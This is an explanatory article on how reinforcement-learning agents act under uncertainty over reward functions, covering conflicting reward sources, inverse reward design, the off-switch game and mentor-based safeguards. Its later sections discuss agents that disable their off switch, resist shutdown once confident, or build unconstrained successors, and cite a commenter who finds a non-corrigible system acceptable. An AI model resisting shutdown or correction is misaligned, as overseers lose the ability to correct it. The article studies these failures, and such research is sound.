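# The trade-off between conservatism and informativeness when an agent acts on a broad distribution over reward functions

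## Why an agent would hold a broad distribution over reward functions

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. Its designers have to supply the reward function, a rule that gives a score to each state of the world, and this is hard to do well. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) points out that even small errors in a reward function can lead to unsafe behaviour. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let the agent infer the intended reward function from evidence about what people want, such as demonstrations, ratings, spoken instructions or the press of an off switch. Such evidence rarely narrows the possibilities to a single reward function, so the agent can hold a probability distribution over many candidates and choose the actions that do best on average across them.

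A broad distribution is more likely to include the reward function that the designers intend, and it can lead the agent to avoid irreversible actions. However, it gives the agent less guidance on what to do. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, described this as a trade-off between conservatism and informativeness. They studied an agent given two conflicting reward functions learned from different sources.

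In their example, a woman called Alice says she wants avocado toast, which is healthy, but she almost always eats cake. A program that infers preferences from language may conclude with high confidence that Alice prefers toast, while one that infers them from past choices may conclude, also with high confidence, that she prefers cake. At least one of them is wrong. Perhaps Alice praised the toast to impress her friends, and the language program didn't account for that. Or perhaps she wants to eat better but gives in at weak moments, which the other program mistook for a preference. The agent can't determine from the two outputs which explanation is correct.

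### States, policies and features

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a horizon, which is the number of steps the agent plans for. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An agent following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory.

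Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider rewards that are linear in features. A feature is a number that describes some aspect of a state, and the reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features:

r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + … + θₙfₙ(s)

The weights θ define the reward function, and θ* denotes the weights people intend. A policy's feature expectations, written F, are the average total of each feature per trajectory. The policy's expected total reward is the weighted sum θ·F, so F is all one needs to score it under a given θ.

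Suppose an agent serves Alice one snack a day for ten days, and the two features count cakes and toasts. A policy that serves cake on seven days and toast on three has F = (7, 3). Under the weights θ = (1, 2), it earns 7 + 6 = 13, while the best policy, toast every day, earns 20. Toast every day is also the best policy under θ = (1, 50). The two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so an observer who saw only ten days of toast could not tell them apart.

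### From evidence to a distribution

In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert demonstrates a task and an algorithm looks for reward functions under which the demonstrations would be good choices. Usually, many different reward functions qualify. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the field back to work by Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng around 2000. Some later researchers treated the problem as Bayesian inference, while others tried to identify the entire set of plausible rewards.

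Human demonstrators make mistakes, so many algorithms rely on a noisily rational model of behaviour, also called Boltzmann-rational. The person in this model acts almost at random when the options are nearly equal in value, and nearly always picks the best option when it is much better than the rest. In symbols, the probability of action a in state s is

π(a | s) = exp[k(Q(s, a) − V(s))]

where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking that action, V(s) is a normalising term that makes the probabilities add up to one, and k sets how rational the person is. An algorithm called soft value iteration computes Q and V by working backwards from the last step. With k = 1 and two actions, the person chooses the better one 52% of the time if it is better by 0.1, and more than 99% of the time if it is better by 5.

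The same model also applies to feedback other than demonstrations. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of feedback can be read as a noisily rational choice from a set of options, even when nobody lists the options. For instance, a person who switches a robot off has chosen that over leaving it running.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied this reasoning to reward functions that a designer writes by hand. The designer has certain training environments in mind and picks a reward that produces good behaviour there. The written reward is therefore evidence about which behaviour is good in those environments, and the agent should not read it as a complete definition of the goal. If θ′ is the written reward, the assumption is that

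p(θ′ | θ*) ∝ exp(β θ*·F(θ′))

Here F(θ′) denotes the feature expectations of an agent that optimises θ′ in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent inverts the formula with Bayes' rule to obtain a distribution over θ*. β has a concrete meaning in one of the paper's approximations, where the agent works out how θ′ would make it behave in training, then runs inverse reinforcement learning as if it had seen β expert demonstrations of that behaviour.

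This usefully keeps the distribution broad over how to value features missing from the training environment. If that environment contained no lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to identical behaviour there, so both remain likely. In simulation, a cautious planner with this distribution steered around lava when it first met some. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and leaves out systematic bias on the designer's part. The method also cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives some probability to a reward close to the intended one.

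### Multiplying likelihoods when the sources conflict

Suppose now that one procedure has produced the weights θᴬ from what Alice said, and another has produced θᴮ from what she ate. Bayes' rule combines them as follows:

p(θ* | θᴬ, θᴮ) ∝ p(θ*) · p(θᴬ | θ*) · p(θᴮ | θ*)

The term p(θ*) is the prior, the agent's probabilities before it sees any evidence. Each of the other two terms is a likelihood, the probability that a source would yield the reward it did if θ* were the intended one. Calculating a likelihood requires an observation model, a set of assumptions about how people's wishes turn into words or actions. The formula also assumes that the sources are independent given θ*. Jeon and colleagues give the same product for any number of signals, and it remains current practice. Baur and colleagues use it to combine demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops.

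The product is correct if every observation model is correct. In that case, a candidate reward that any one source makes nearly impossible should be ruled out. But if the language program has the wrong model of how Alice talks, its likelihood may be close to zero at her true preferences. Multiplying by that likelihood would effectively remove those preferences from the distribution, however strongly her past choices support them, because the formula has no term for the possibility that an observation model is wrong.

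Numbers make the failure plain. Among the methods that Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare is a Gaussian one, in which each source reports the true weights plus normally distributed noise. Take a single weight w, a flat prior, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. One source reports +10 and the other −10. The product of the likelihoods is

exp(−(w − 10)²/2) · exp(−(w + 10)²/2) = exp(−100) · exp(−w²)

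The constant exp(−100) disappears when the agent rescales the probabilities to add up to one, leaving a normal distribution with mean 0, variance ½ and standard deviation of about 0.71. Both reports lie about 14 standard deviations from the mean. If w is the weight on cake, the agent has received strong evidence both that cake is very good and that it is very bad, yet it ends up nearly certain that cake hardly matters. The probability that w is more than 3 from zero is about 2 in 100,000.

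The disagreement affected only the constant exp(−100), which the rescaling discards, so the width of the distribution depends only on the noise levels that the modeller chose beforehand. Reports of +1,000 and −1,000 also give a standard deviation of 0.71, and so do two reports of exactly +10. Assuming more noise from the start does not help much. A standard deviation of 10 for each source would widen the result to 7.1, enough to make both original reports plausible, but the agent would then be just as unsure when its sources agreed.

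O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution*, reviewed fifty years of statistical work on this problem and judged a compromise unrealistic when it conflicts with the sources it came from. The alternative they reviewed is to use heavy-tailed noise distributions, under which a very large error is unlikely but not absurd. If Cauchy noise of scale 1 replaces the normal noise in the example, the same two reports produce a far more sensible distribution, with peaks near +10 and −10 that are each about 25 times as high as the density at zero.

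Heavy tails are only a partial answer. They typically resolve a conflict by favouring one source and, as the conflict grows, rejecting the other partly or entirely. This is reasonable when one measurement among many is faulty, but with Alice there are two sources and no good reason to discard either. The theory that O'Hagan and Pericchi reviewed also did not cover models as complex as those in routine use.

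### Better models of people

An alternative is to repair the observation models and keep the multiplication, and there is some support for this. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating people's rationality is particularly harmful, and that an algorithm does better if it estimates the rationality parameter from data. Many known human biases are roughly equivalent to a noisily rational model with the right parameter. Estimating the parameter should therefore help with errors that resemble noise. It is less clear that it would help with Alice, because a person who eats cake every day looks like a very rational person who loves cake.

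Skalse and Abate (2024) give a more general reason for doubt in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They conclude that very mild departures from the assumed model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They add that real human behaviour is much more complex than any of the common models.

The damage depends on which model is wrong. Baur and colleagues tested this with simulated feedback in small grid worlds, corrupting one type of feedback at a time without changing the algorithm's assumptions. An agent that combined all four types kept at least 90% of its performance when comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted. When the demonstrator was noisier than the algorithm assumed, performance fell to between 38% and 50% of its former level, even though each world had only one demonstration alongside 64 comparisons, 64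 ratings and 256 stop signals. So plain multiplication can tolerate a good deal of error if several sound sources outweigh the bad one, but not always. The experiments tested errors of noise and calibration. Two sources that contradict each other are a harder case, because there is no third source to correct them.

### The retreat to a broader distribution

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the agent remain uncertain about which reward is true and retreat to a broader distribution. In Alice's case, this distribution would give substantial probability both to rewards that favour cake and to rewards that favour toast. Depending on the method, it might also include rewards that lie between the two input rewards or combine some weights from each. The researchers also set out four properties that a good distribution should have and introduce a method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD),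 which builds the distribution from the behaviour that each input reward produces.

Conservatism means keeping many candidate reward functions in the distribution and avoiding acts that would be bad under some of them. A conservative agent in Alice's kitchen would not use up the last ingredients for toast to bake a cake. Informativeness is how well the distribution singles out what the agent should do. A distribution that gave equal probability to every reward function and its exact opposite would include the intended one, but every plan would have an expected reward of zero, so the agent would have no reason to choose one plan over another. A distribution with all its probability on one reward function would fully specify what the agent should do, but it would not protect against that function being wrong.

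The difficulty is greatest where the two input rewards agree, because both may favour the same behaviour and be wrong. It seems sensible for the agent to treat their agreement as settling the matter and act on it, but the more it relies on that agreement, the less robust it is to errors the rewards share.

A general-purpose robot cannot avoid the trade-off by learning the true reward before it acts, because it always has some open questions about its owners' wishes. Most of these have no bearing on the task at hand. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of a household robot, whose owners would not be happy if it had to learn how they want the walls painted before it would bake a cake. Some questions, such as those about lava, arise only when the robot reaches a new environment. The robot therefore has to obtain what reward it can now, gather information as it goes, and preserve its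 option value, which is its ability to pursue any of the candidate rewards later, when it knows more.

Researchers study this situation as an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes this as a game in which a user and an assistant act in a shared environment and share a reward function, but the assistant starts out uncertain what that function is. Krasheninnikov and colleagues examined learning and option value separately because the algorithms available at the time required a lot of computation and worked only in environments where option value was not a concern. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues have since presented, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game, in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. They measure an assistant by the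 gap between the total reward the pair collects and the total under the best joint policies in hindsight, so reward lost through bad actions while the assistant is still learning counts in full.

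## When a wider distribution makes an agent cautious: the mathematics

A wider reward distribution can make an agent that maximises expected reward more cautious only if the agent can still learn something about the intended reward before it commits itself. If it can't, it behaves exactly as it would under a narrow distribution with the same mean.

### Why the spread drops out

Averaged over the whole distribution, a policy's expected reward θ·F is

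E[θ·F] = E[θ]·F

F can be factored out of the average because it depends on the policy and the environment, not on which θ people intend. The agent therefore ranks policies exactly as it would if it were certain the weights were E[θ].

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, state this equivalence for robot planning. In their method, a designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment, and the robot uses them all to infer a distribution over reward functions and plans with its mean. They note that planning with the mean ignores uncertainty. The method still worked well in their two user studies, where it lost on average 69.8% less reward in new environments than a single reward function tuned for all the training environments at once.

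The result also holds when rewards are not linear in features. The agent then maximises the average of the candidate reward functions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe this as well known for Markov decision processes, and point out that it assumes the agent cannot learn more about its reward function.

Suppose the agent in Alice's kitchen knows that toast has a weight of 0.9, while cake has a weight of either 0 or 2 with equal probability. The mean weight on cake is 1, so the agent serves cake on all ten days and expects 10 points, against 9 for toast. Now let the weight on cake be either −99 or 101 with equal probability. The mean is still 1, so the agent still serves cake on all ten days, but it now has an even chance of scoring −990.

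Unknown features work the same way. An agent that has never encountered lava might give equal probability to lava weights of −10 and +10. The mean is zero, so the agent treats lava like bare ground. If crossing five squares of lava saves three steps with a reward of −0.1 each, the agent crosses for an expected gain of 0.3, despite a 50% chance that the lava gives a total reward of −50. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* avoided lava because it also had a risk-averse planner.

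The agent would avoid lava if its designers thought unfamiliar things were usually harmful. If they gave lava's weight a 60% chance of being −10 and a 40% chance of being +10, the mean would be −2 and the shortcut would no longer be worthwhile. But an agent certain that the weight was −2 would behave identically, so the avoidance comes from the mean, not the spread. An agent that doesn't learn more about the reward responds to the spread only if it maximises something other than expected reward, as in worst-case planning for robots or the variance penalties that some researchers use to train language models.

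### Armstrong's left-or-right robot

A tiny difference in probability between two reward functions can determine all of an agent's behaviour, which may seem perverse. In 2019, Stuart Armstrong gave the example of a robot that can move one square left or right each turn, or stay where it is. One candidate reward function gives 1 for every turn on the left square, and the other gives 1 for every turn on the right square. A robot that assigns them probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9% goes left and stays there forever.

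Armstrong argued that this policy has the higher expected score under both reward functions if it is judged before anyone knows the probabilities. Suppose the right-hand reward is the intended one and is equally likely to turn out to be the more or the less probable candidate. Over 100 turns, a robot that commits to the more probable candidate has an even chance of earning about 100 points, or 50 on average. A robot that shuttles between the two ends averages less than 50 because it spends some turns on the middle square, where neither reward gives points.

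An agent that maximizes the mean reward will also compromise if a good compromise is available. Armstrong added a square worth 0.7 under the left-hand reward function and 0.5 under the right-hand one. Its expected value is 0.60 per turn, against 0.501 for the left square, so the robot goes there. However, the robot will just as readily go to a square worth 1.5 under the left-hand function and −0.1 under the right-hand one, which averages 0.70. It then does active harm according to a reward function it considers almost 50% likely.

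Armstrong's defence of the Bayesian mixture comes with several conditions:

- The intended reward has to be among the candidates, and the learning process must not mark it down for being complex. Armstrong considered this the hardest condition to meet, because proxies tend to be simpler than what people want.
- The candidates need comparable scales. Otherwise a reward function that can reach 1,000 will outweigh one that can reach 1, even if its probability is only 1%.
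- If people's preferences have diminishing returns, the model has to include them. Suppose that after n turns on a square, the next turn there pays 1/(log n + 1). With natural logarithms, the robot's payment on the left falls to about 0.18 after 100 turns, while an unused right square still pays close to 1. Armstrong found that a robot with such rewards, which also discounts the future, keeps returning to both squares for ever, whatever probabilities it gives them, as long as neither is zero.

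Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on combining rewards, replied that the example leaves out learning. He said that an agent that can gather information about the intended reward will almost always do worse if it treats the most probable reward, or the average, as a fixed target, and Armstrong agreed.

### What waiting is worth

*utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* makes the same distinction in more general terms. The entropy of the distribution measures how uncertain the agent is now, but a very uncertain agent may still act on the mean if it expects no future observation to change its beliefs. Caution comes from how much the agent expects its beliefs to change. The post measures this by the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the later distribution and the present one, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another.

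In a small example, an agent can take an irreversible action that is worth either 1 + s or 1 − s, with equal probability, or do nothing, which is worth 0. It can also wait, which lowers its payoff by 0.25 but lets it learn which value is correct before deciding.

Acting immediately is worth 1 on average whatever s is. If s is 1 or less, the act is never harmful, so the agent will go ahead whatever it learns, and waiting is worth 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If s is greater than 1, the agent will go ahead only after good news, which makes waiting worth

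½(1 + s) + ½(0) − 0.25 = (1 + s)/2 − 0.25

| s | Possible values of the act | Act now | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 only | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 or 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 or −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 or −1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 4 or −2 | 1 | 1.75 |

The agent acts at once when s is at most 1.5 and waits when s is larger. The mean is the same in every row, so the change in behaviour comes entirely from the spread. Waiting lets the agent keep the good outcome and replace the bad one with zero, which is worth more when the outcomes are further apart.

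The act also has to be irreversible. If the agent could undo it without loss, it could act, see the result and then change course. And if the agent learned nothing by waiting, waiting would be worth 0.75 in every row, and the agent would act immediately even with s = 300.

An agent also loses value when its distribution is wider than it needs to be. Suppose the act is always worth 1, but the designers have given the agent a distribution with s = 3 as a precaution. It waits, learns that the act is fine and carries it out, for a total of 0.75, so it loses 0.25 at every such decision. The opposite mistake loses more in this example: an agent that believes s = 0 when it is really 3 gets 1 on average and forgoes 0.75. A designer who cannot tell the two kinds of decision apart should make the agent wait every time only if more than a quarter of them are dangerous, with s = 3. That may not be true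 of a household robot, which makes many decisions, most of them harmless.

### A penalty in place of the full calculation

In a realistic environment, the agent would have to work out the value of waiting over long sequences of actions and possible answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues avoid this by adapting attainable utility preservation, a method for making agents avoid large side effects. Write Q_r(s, a) for the total reward the agent could still obtain under candidate r after taking action a in state s, and ∅ for doing nothing. The impact of an action is then

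Impact(s, a) = E_r[max(Q_r(s, ∅) − Q_r(s, a), 0)]

The agent chooses the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) − λ·Impact(s, a), where λ sets how heavily losses count. Impact(s, a) averages only the losses across the candidate reward functions, so a gain under one candidate cannot cancel a loss under another, as it could in an ordinary mean.

In the example above, with a single chance to act, the impact is zero when s is below 1 and (s − 1)/2 when s is above 1. The agent acts as long as 1 exceeds λ(s − 1)/2. With λ = 4, it stops acting once s reaches 1.5, the same threshold as for the agent that could wait for an answer. But the penalty applies whether or not an answer will arrive, and the designers have to pick λ by hand.

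Earlier methods subtracted the penalty from the reward, which discouraged the agent from starting any plan with a large impact. Krasheninnikov and colleagues apply the penalty only when the agent selects its next action. Their agent could begin baking a cake, then stop before using up the last ingredients and ask for more information about the reward.

This kind of planning fails if the distribution is too wide. When almost every action greatly reduces how well the agent could later do under some candidate reward function, doing nothing always looks best. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore want the distribution to be informative enough that the agent need not preserve its ability to do things nobody is likely to want.

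### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues turned the same reasoning into a model of when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action that is worth u to the person, and it does not know u. It can act straight away, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person is rational, she allows the action when u is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative. Deferring to her is therefore worth E[max(u, 0)], and the robot's gain from it is

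E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

This gain is the smaller of the average harm the person would prevent and the average benefit she would allow, so it is never negative. For the act with s = 3, u is either 4 or −2, so the gain is 2 − 1 = 1. Subtracting the 0.25 lost by waiting leaves 0.75, the advantage of waiting shown in the table.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, she has a 60% chance of approving, and the average value when she approves is 30, so asking is worth 18. In a variant, the value lies between −10 and 90. Booking is then worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5.

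Both distributions are 100 wide, yet the gain from asking falls from 8 to 0.5. The gain depends on how much of the distribution lies on the other side of zero from its mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the same pattern for normal distributions, where the gain grows with the standard deviation and shrinks as the mean moves away from zero. If the mean is 1, the gain is about 0.004 when the standard deviation is 0.5, 0.08 when it is 1 and 0.76 when it is 3.

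People make mistakes, and a robot that knows this has less reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. There is little doubt about what the car should do, and the toddler's use of an off switch would reveal almost nothing about whether the car was driving well. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they find that the gain becomes

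σ²·E[π′(u)] − |μ|·P(C)

Here π(u) is the probability that the person allows an action worth u, and π′ is its slope, which is larger when her decisions follow u closely. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if it were overruled at random.

In the hotel example, a small chance of miscommunication can be enough to stop Rob deferring. Neth considers a noisy channel that sometimes turns Alice's yes into a no, or the reverse. If this happens with probability ε and Rob obeys whatever he hears, asking is worth 18 − 26ε with the first distribution and 40.5 − 41ε with the second. Rob should therefore defer at error rates up to 31% with the first distribution, but only up to about 1.2% with the second, where he is more confident. At an error rate of 5%, the more confident Rob would calculate that booking was still worth 11 on average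 after hearing Alice say no.

Two later papers treat human error more generally. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the person's utilities from signals she sends. If she is only boundedly rational, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch.

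Widening the distribution can make an agent less useful even as it makes the agent more cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received a noisy observation of a customer's preferences, and varied how uncertain the robot was afterwards. More uncertainty always gave the robot a stronger incentive to defer, but the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Beyond that point, it made too little use of the observation and proposed worse actions. Its value fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

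### When the incentive to defer fails

The off-switch result resembles a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that real AI agents would meet these conditions. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that gives any probability to updating wrongly will sometimes do better to refuse free information. The same is true of some agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, because they give more weight to the possibility that evidence will mislead them. The two sources of caution may therefore conflict, since a risk-averse planner may keep a robot out of the lava but also weaken its reason to ask about lava.

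Even if Good's conditions hold, the gain from deferring approaches zero as the agent becomes confident. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the agent has learned all it can from people, it has no reason to let them correct it. If it foresees this, it may resist shutdown earlier so that it can finish learning and act on the results. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges a related gap in its model. Its robot can learn only from the person's decision, but a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and decide for itself.

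How serious this is depends on what the agent has learned. One commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* was not convinced by the objection, arguing that if the final distribution is a good one, maximising expected reward under it seems fine, even though the system would prevent people from shutting it down. The system would be aligned but not corrigible, pursuing the right goal without accepting correction. This argument is reassuring only if the intended reward, or something close to it, had a reasonable probability to begin with.

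Nothing in the formula shows when this is not so. Suppose an action is worth between 1 and 3 under every candidate reward function, but its true value is −50. The calculated gain from deferring is zero, so the agent would act without asking if asking carried even a small penalty. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that covers the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It might consult people at length about colours but never ask whether they want paperclips. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result presupposes an agent that already tries to optimise a human's utility, and that building one is itself a difficult open problem.

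### Does Bayes beat Goodhart?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people or machines optimise it hard. Armstrong had claimed that an agent could avoid this problem by representing its uncertainty about the reward properly. Abram Demski disputed the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. He questioned why a weighted average of several approximately correct reward functions should be safe to optimise if a single one is dangerous, since the average is also an approximation. The average may withstand more optimisation, but he saw no reason to think that it would never fail.

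A broad distribution gives the agent some incentive to hedge, but Demski considered that incentive weak. Suppose all the candidate reward functions give scores between 0 and 1, and the intended reward has probability w. A plan that scores 0 on the intended reward and 1 on all the others has an expected score of 1 − w, while a plan that does the reverse has an expected score of w. So unless w is greater than ½, the agent may ignore the intended reward even though the distribution includes it.

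Armstrong replied that this worst case assumes a reward roughly linear in resources. He argued that the losses should be limited if the intended reward falls steeply when an important feature is missing and the agent's model includes that fact. He also defined the intended reward as the output of a specified process for working out human preferences, so it is one of the candidates by definition. Demski accepted that plausible candidates would overlap, since they all have to fit the same evidence about what people want. He thought the overlap would help but probably not enough, and he doubted that people have an exact utility function for the distribution to contain.

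Much of the remaining disagreement concerned unusual plans. Candidate rewards that fit the same human feedback will give similar scores in situations like those where people gave the feedback, but may differ widely elsewhere. One commenter saw this as a safeguard, because it is valuable to ask the overseer before going ahead if even one plausible candidate gives a plan a very low score. Demski answered that the value of information cannot justify asking questions indefinitely, so the agent must eventually optimise whatever mixture of candidates is left. There are many more unusual plans than familiar ones, and a powerful search will look among them for plans that most candidates score extremely highly, whatever scores the others give.

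Demski mentioned an alternative to averaging, which is to raise each candidate's score to the power of that candidate's probability and multiply the results. For example, two candidates might have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Plan A scores 0 and 1 on them, and plan B scores 0.5 and 0.6. The averages are 0.60 and 0.56, so an agent that maximises expected reward chooses plan A, despite its zero score on the first candidate. The weighted products are 0 and about 0.56, so an agent using Demski's alternative chooses plan B. Demski expected this rule to have problems of its own, and one is easy to see. A plan that scores zero on any candidate, however improbable, has a product of zero, so a very broad distribution might leave the agent with no acceptable plan.

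### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose an agent that maximises expected reward at nearly all times and still avoids unfamiliar actions. The agent is uncertain about the whole environment, including its rewards. It builds on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

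The real environment pays rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses also allow a very bad reward of −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose. Suppose that it gives probability p to receiving −L for ever from now on. The value of continuing, on a scale where constant rewards of 1 are worth 1, is then at most

1 − (L + 1)p

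The agent hands control to a mentor, which may be a human operator or a trusted AI policy, whenever the value of its best plan falls to −1 or lower. It is certain to do so once p reaches 2/(L + 1), or 0.2% when L is 999. In effect, Ebtekar and Cohen widen the distribution in only one direction, which lowers the mean in unfamiliar situations, whereas the symmetrical uncertainty about lava left the mean at zero.

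The agent becomes pessimistic about new events because its experience cannot rule out the hypothesis that an event which has never occurred will trigger −L from then on. The agent gives this hypothesis more weight if a short program can describe the event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant, the agent's own optimising policy will never cause the event before a mentor does. If a mentor causes it, the mentors are still in control at that point and can take precautions or shut the agent down.

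Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, to show the agent strategies that it would not try alone. Over T steps, the agent does about as well as its best mentor or better, except on a number of steps that grows roughly as T^(2/3). The expected number of steps on which a mentor takes over because of low confidence is bounded, however long the agent runs.

That bound is proportional to L, and the bound on lost performance contains terms in L². Guarding against events that take one more bit to describe means doubling L, which doubles the first bound and roughly quadruples the L² terms in the second. The actual values may be much lower than these bounds, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that only experiments can show whether a practical compromise exists.

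The guarantees assume that the real environment is among the hypotheses, that its rewards are never negative and that the mentors themselves are safe. They do not require the intended reward to be in the distribution, which avoids part of Demski's objection, but they depend heavily on the mentors. Because the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, it will also be barred from any simply described achievement that is beyond the mentors. The exact agent is not computable, and a closely related computable version would still be very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor might then be unable to stop.

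## Four properties asked of the distribution

The options an agent protects and the questions it asks depend on the reward functions in its distribution. To decide what the distribution should contain, Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered what an agent would use it for and derived four desirable properties.

An agent can use the distribution to preserve option value. It can also use it for active reward learning, in which it asks a person questions, usually those it expects to reveal the most about the reward or do the most to prevent bad choices. Designers may also want to use the distribution in a new environment, which is a more demanding use.

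If someone demonstrates how to bake a cake and the agent will work in the same kitchen, any reward function that leads to the right behaviour there is good enough, but it may not be in a new environment. In the earlier snack example, the weights (1, 2) and (1, 50) for cake and toast both led to toast every day. But in a shop that offers either three cakes or one toast, the cakes are better under the first reward function, by 3 to 2, and the toast is better under the second, by 50 to 3. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows more generally that, for a wide class of models of behaviour, a reward learned under one set of transition probabilities may have different optimal policies from the true reward under another set, even if the two sets are similar. The distribution therefore has to contain the intended reward function itself to be safe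 in a new environment.

### Support on feature-wise combinations

If both sources are sound, combining them should narrow the distribution. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources with different kinds of ambiguity leave less ambiguity together than either leaves alone. Krasheninnikov and colleagues study the case where at least one source is wrong. They first consider a simple error, in which each source has some of the weights right and some wrong.

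The support of a distribution is the set of reward functions to which it gives some probability. If θᴬ and θᴮ are the two input rewards, the support should include every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one input or the other:

Θ = {θ : θᵢ is either θᵢᴬ or θᵢᴮ, for every feature i}

There are four of these feature-wise combinations if the inputs differ on two weights, and 1,024 if they differ on ten.

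The argument for including these combinations assumes that each source has a small, independent chance of getting each weight wrong. Suppose that chance is 10%. Before the reports are compared, the probability that exactly one source is wrong about a given weight is 18%, and the probability that both are wrong is 1%. If the sources report different values, at least one is wrong, so one of the two values is correct about 95% of the time (18/19). If they disagree on ten weights, and errors are independent across weights, the probability that the intended reward is among the combinations is about 58%. If each weight has a 30% chance of being wrong, that probability falls to 14%. The property therefore gives good protection only if errors are rare or the sources disagree on few features.

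Giving the combinations substantial probability helps with both option preservation and active learning, because the agent will try to stay able to pursue each combination and can easily learn which one is correct. If the agent will stay in the same environment, the support only needs to include, for each combination, a reward function that leads to the same behaviour.

For an agent that can't learn and has no penalty for closing off options, the extra candidates make no difference. When all the combinations are equally likely, each weight averages (θᵢᴬ + θᵢᴮ)/2, the same as if the agent had kept only the two inputs.

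### Support on intermediate trade-offs

A source may identify the right features but misjudge their relative importance. Krasheninnikov and colleagues define the trade-off point between features i and j as the ratio of their weights, θᵢ/θⱼ. The intended ratio may lie between those of the two inputs, so they want the distribution to support every ratio in between.

In their example, an assistant has to book a flight for Alice. She has said she wants the shortest flight, which gives a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. In the past she has usually preferred cheaper flights, which gives −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The scores are as follows:

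| Flight | Weights (−1, −9) | Weights (−9, −1) | Mean weights (−5, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

The inputs choose the $9 flight and the $1 flight. Their mean chooses the $2 flight, which neither source asked for.

Let r be the weight on hours divided by the weight on dollars, so that an hour is as bad as r dollars. The total costs of the four flights, in dollars, are 1 + 9r, 2 + 5r, 6 + 2r and 9 + r. The $1 flight is best when r is below 1/4, the $2 flight between 1/4 and 4/3, the $6 flight between 4/3 and 3, and the $9 flight above 3. The inputs have r = 9 and r = 1/9, so Alice could want any of the four.

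If the assistant considers the two inputs equally likely and books immediately, the best it can expect is −35, from the $2 flight. If it first asks her which input is correct, it gets −18 in either case. Asking therefore gains 17 points, so the assistant should ask unless the delay or annoyance outweighs that gain.

But an assistant that considers only the two inputs may misunderstand the answer. Suppose it shows Alice all four flights, and she picks the $2 one because her true r is 1. Under the noisily rational model with k = 1, this choice has a probability of about 0.7% if price matters most to her and less than one in a trillion if time does. The assistant becomes almost certain that her weights are (−9, −1), so next time it books her the nine-hour flight. With intermediate ratios in its distribution, it could have learned what she wanted.

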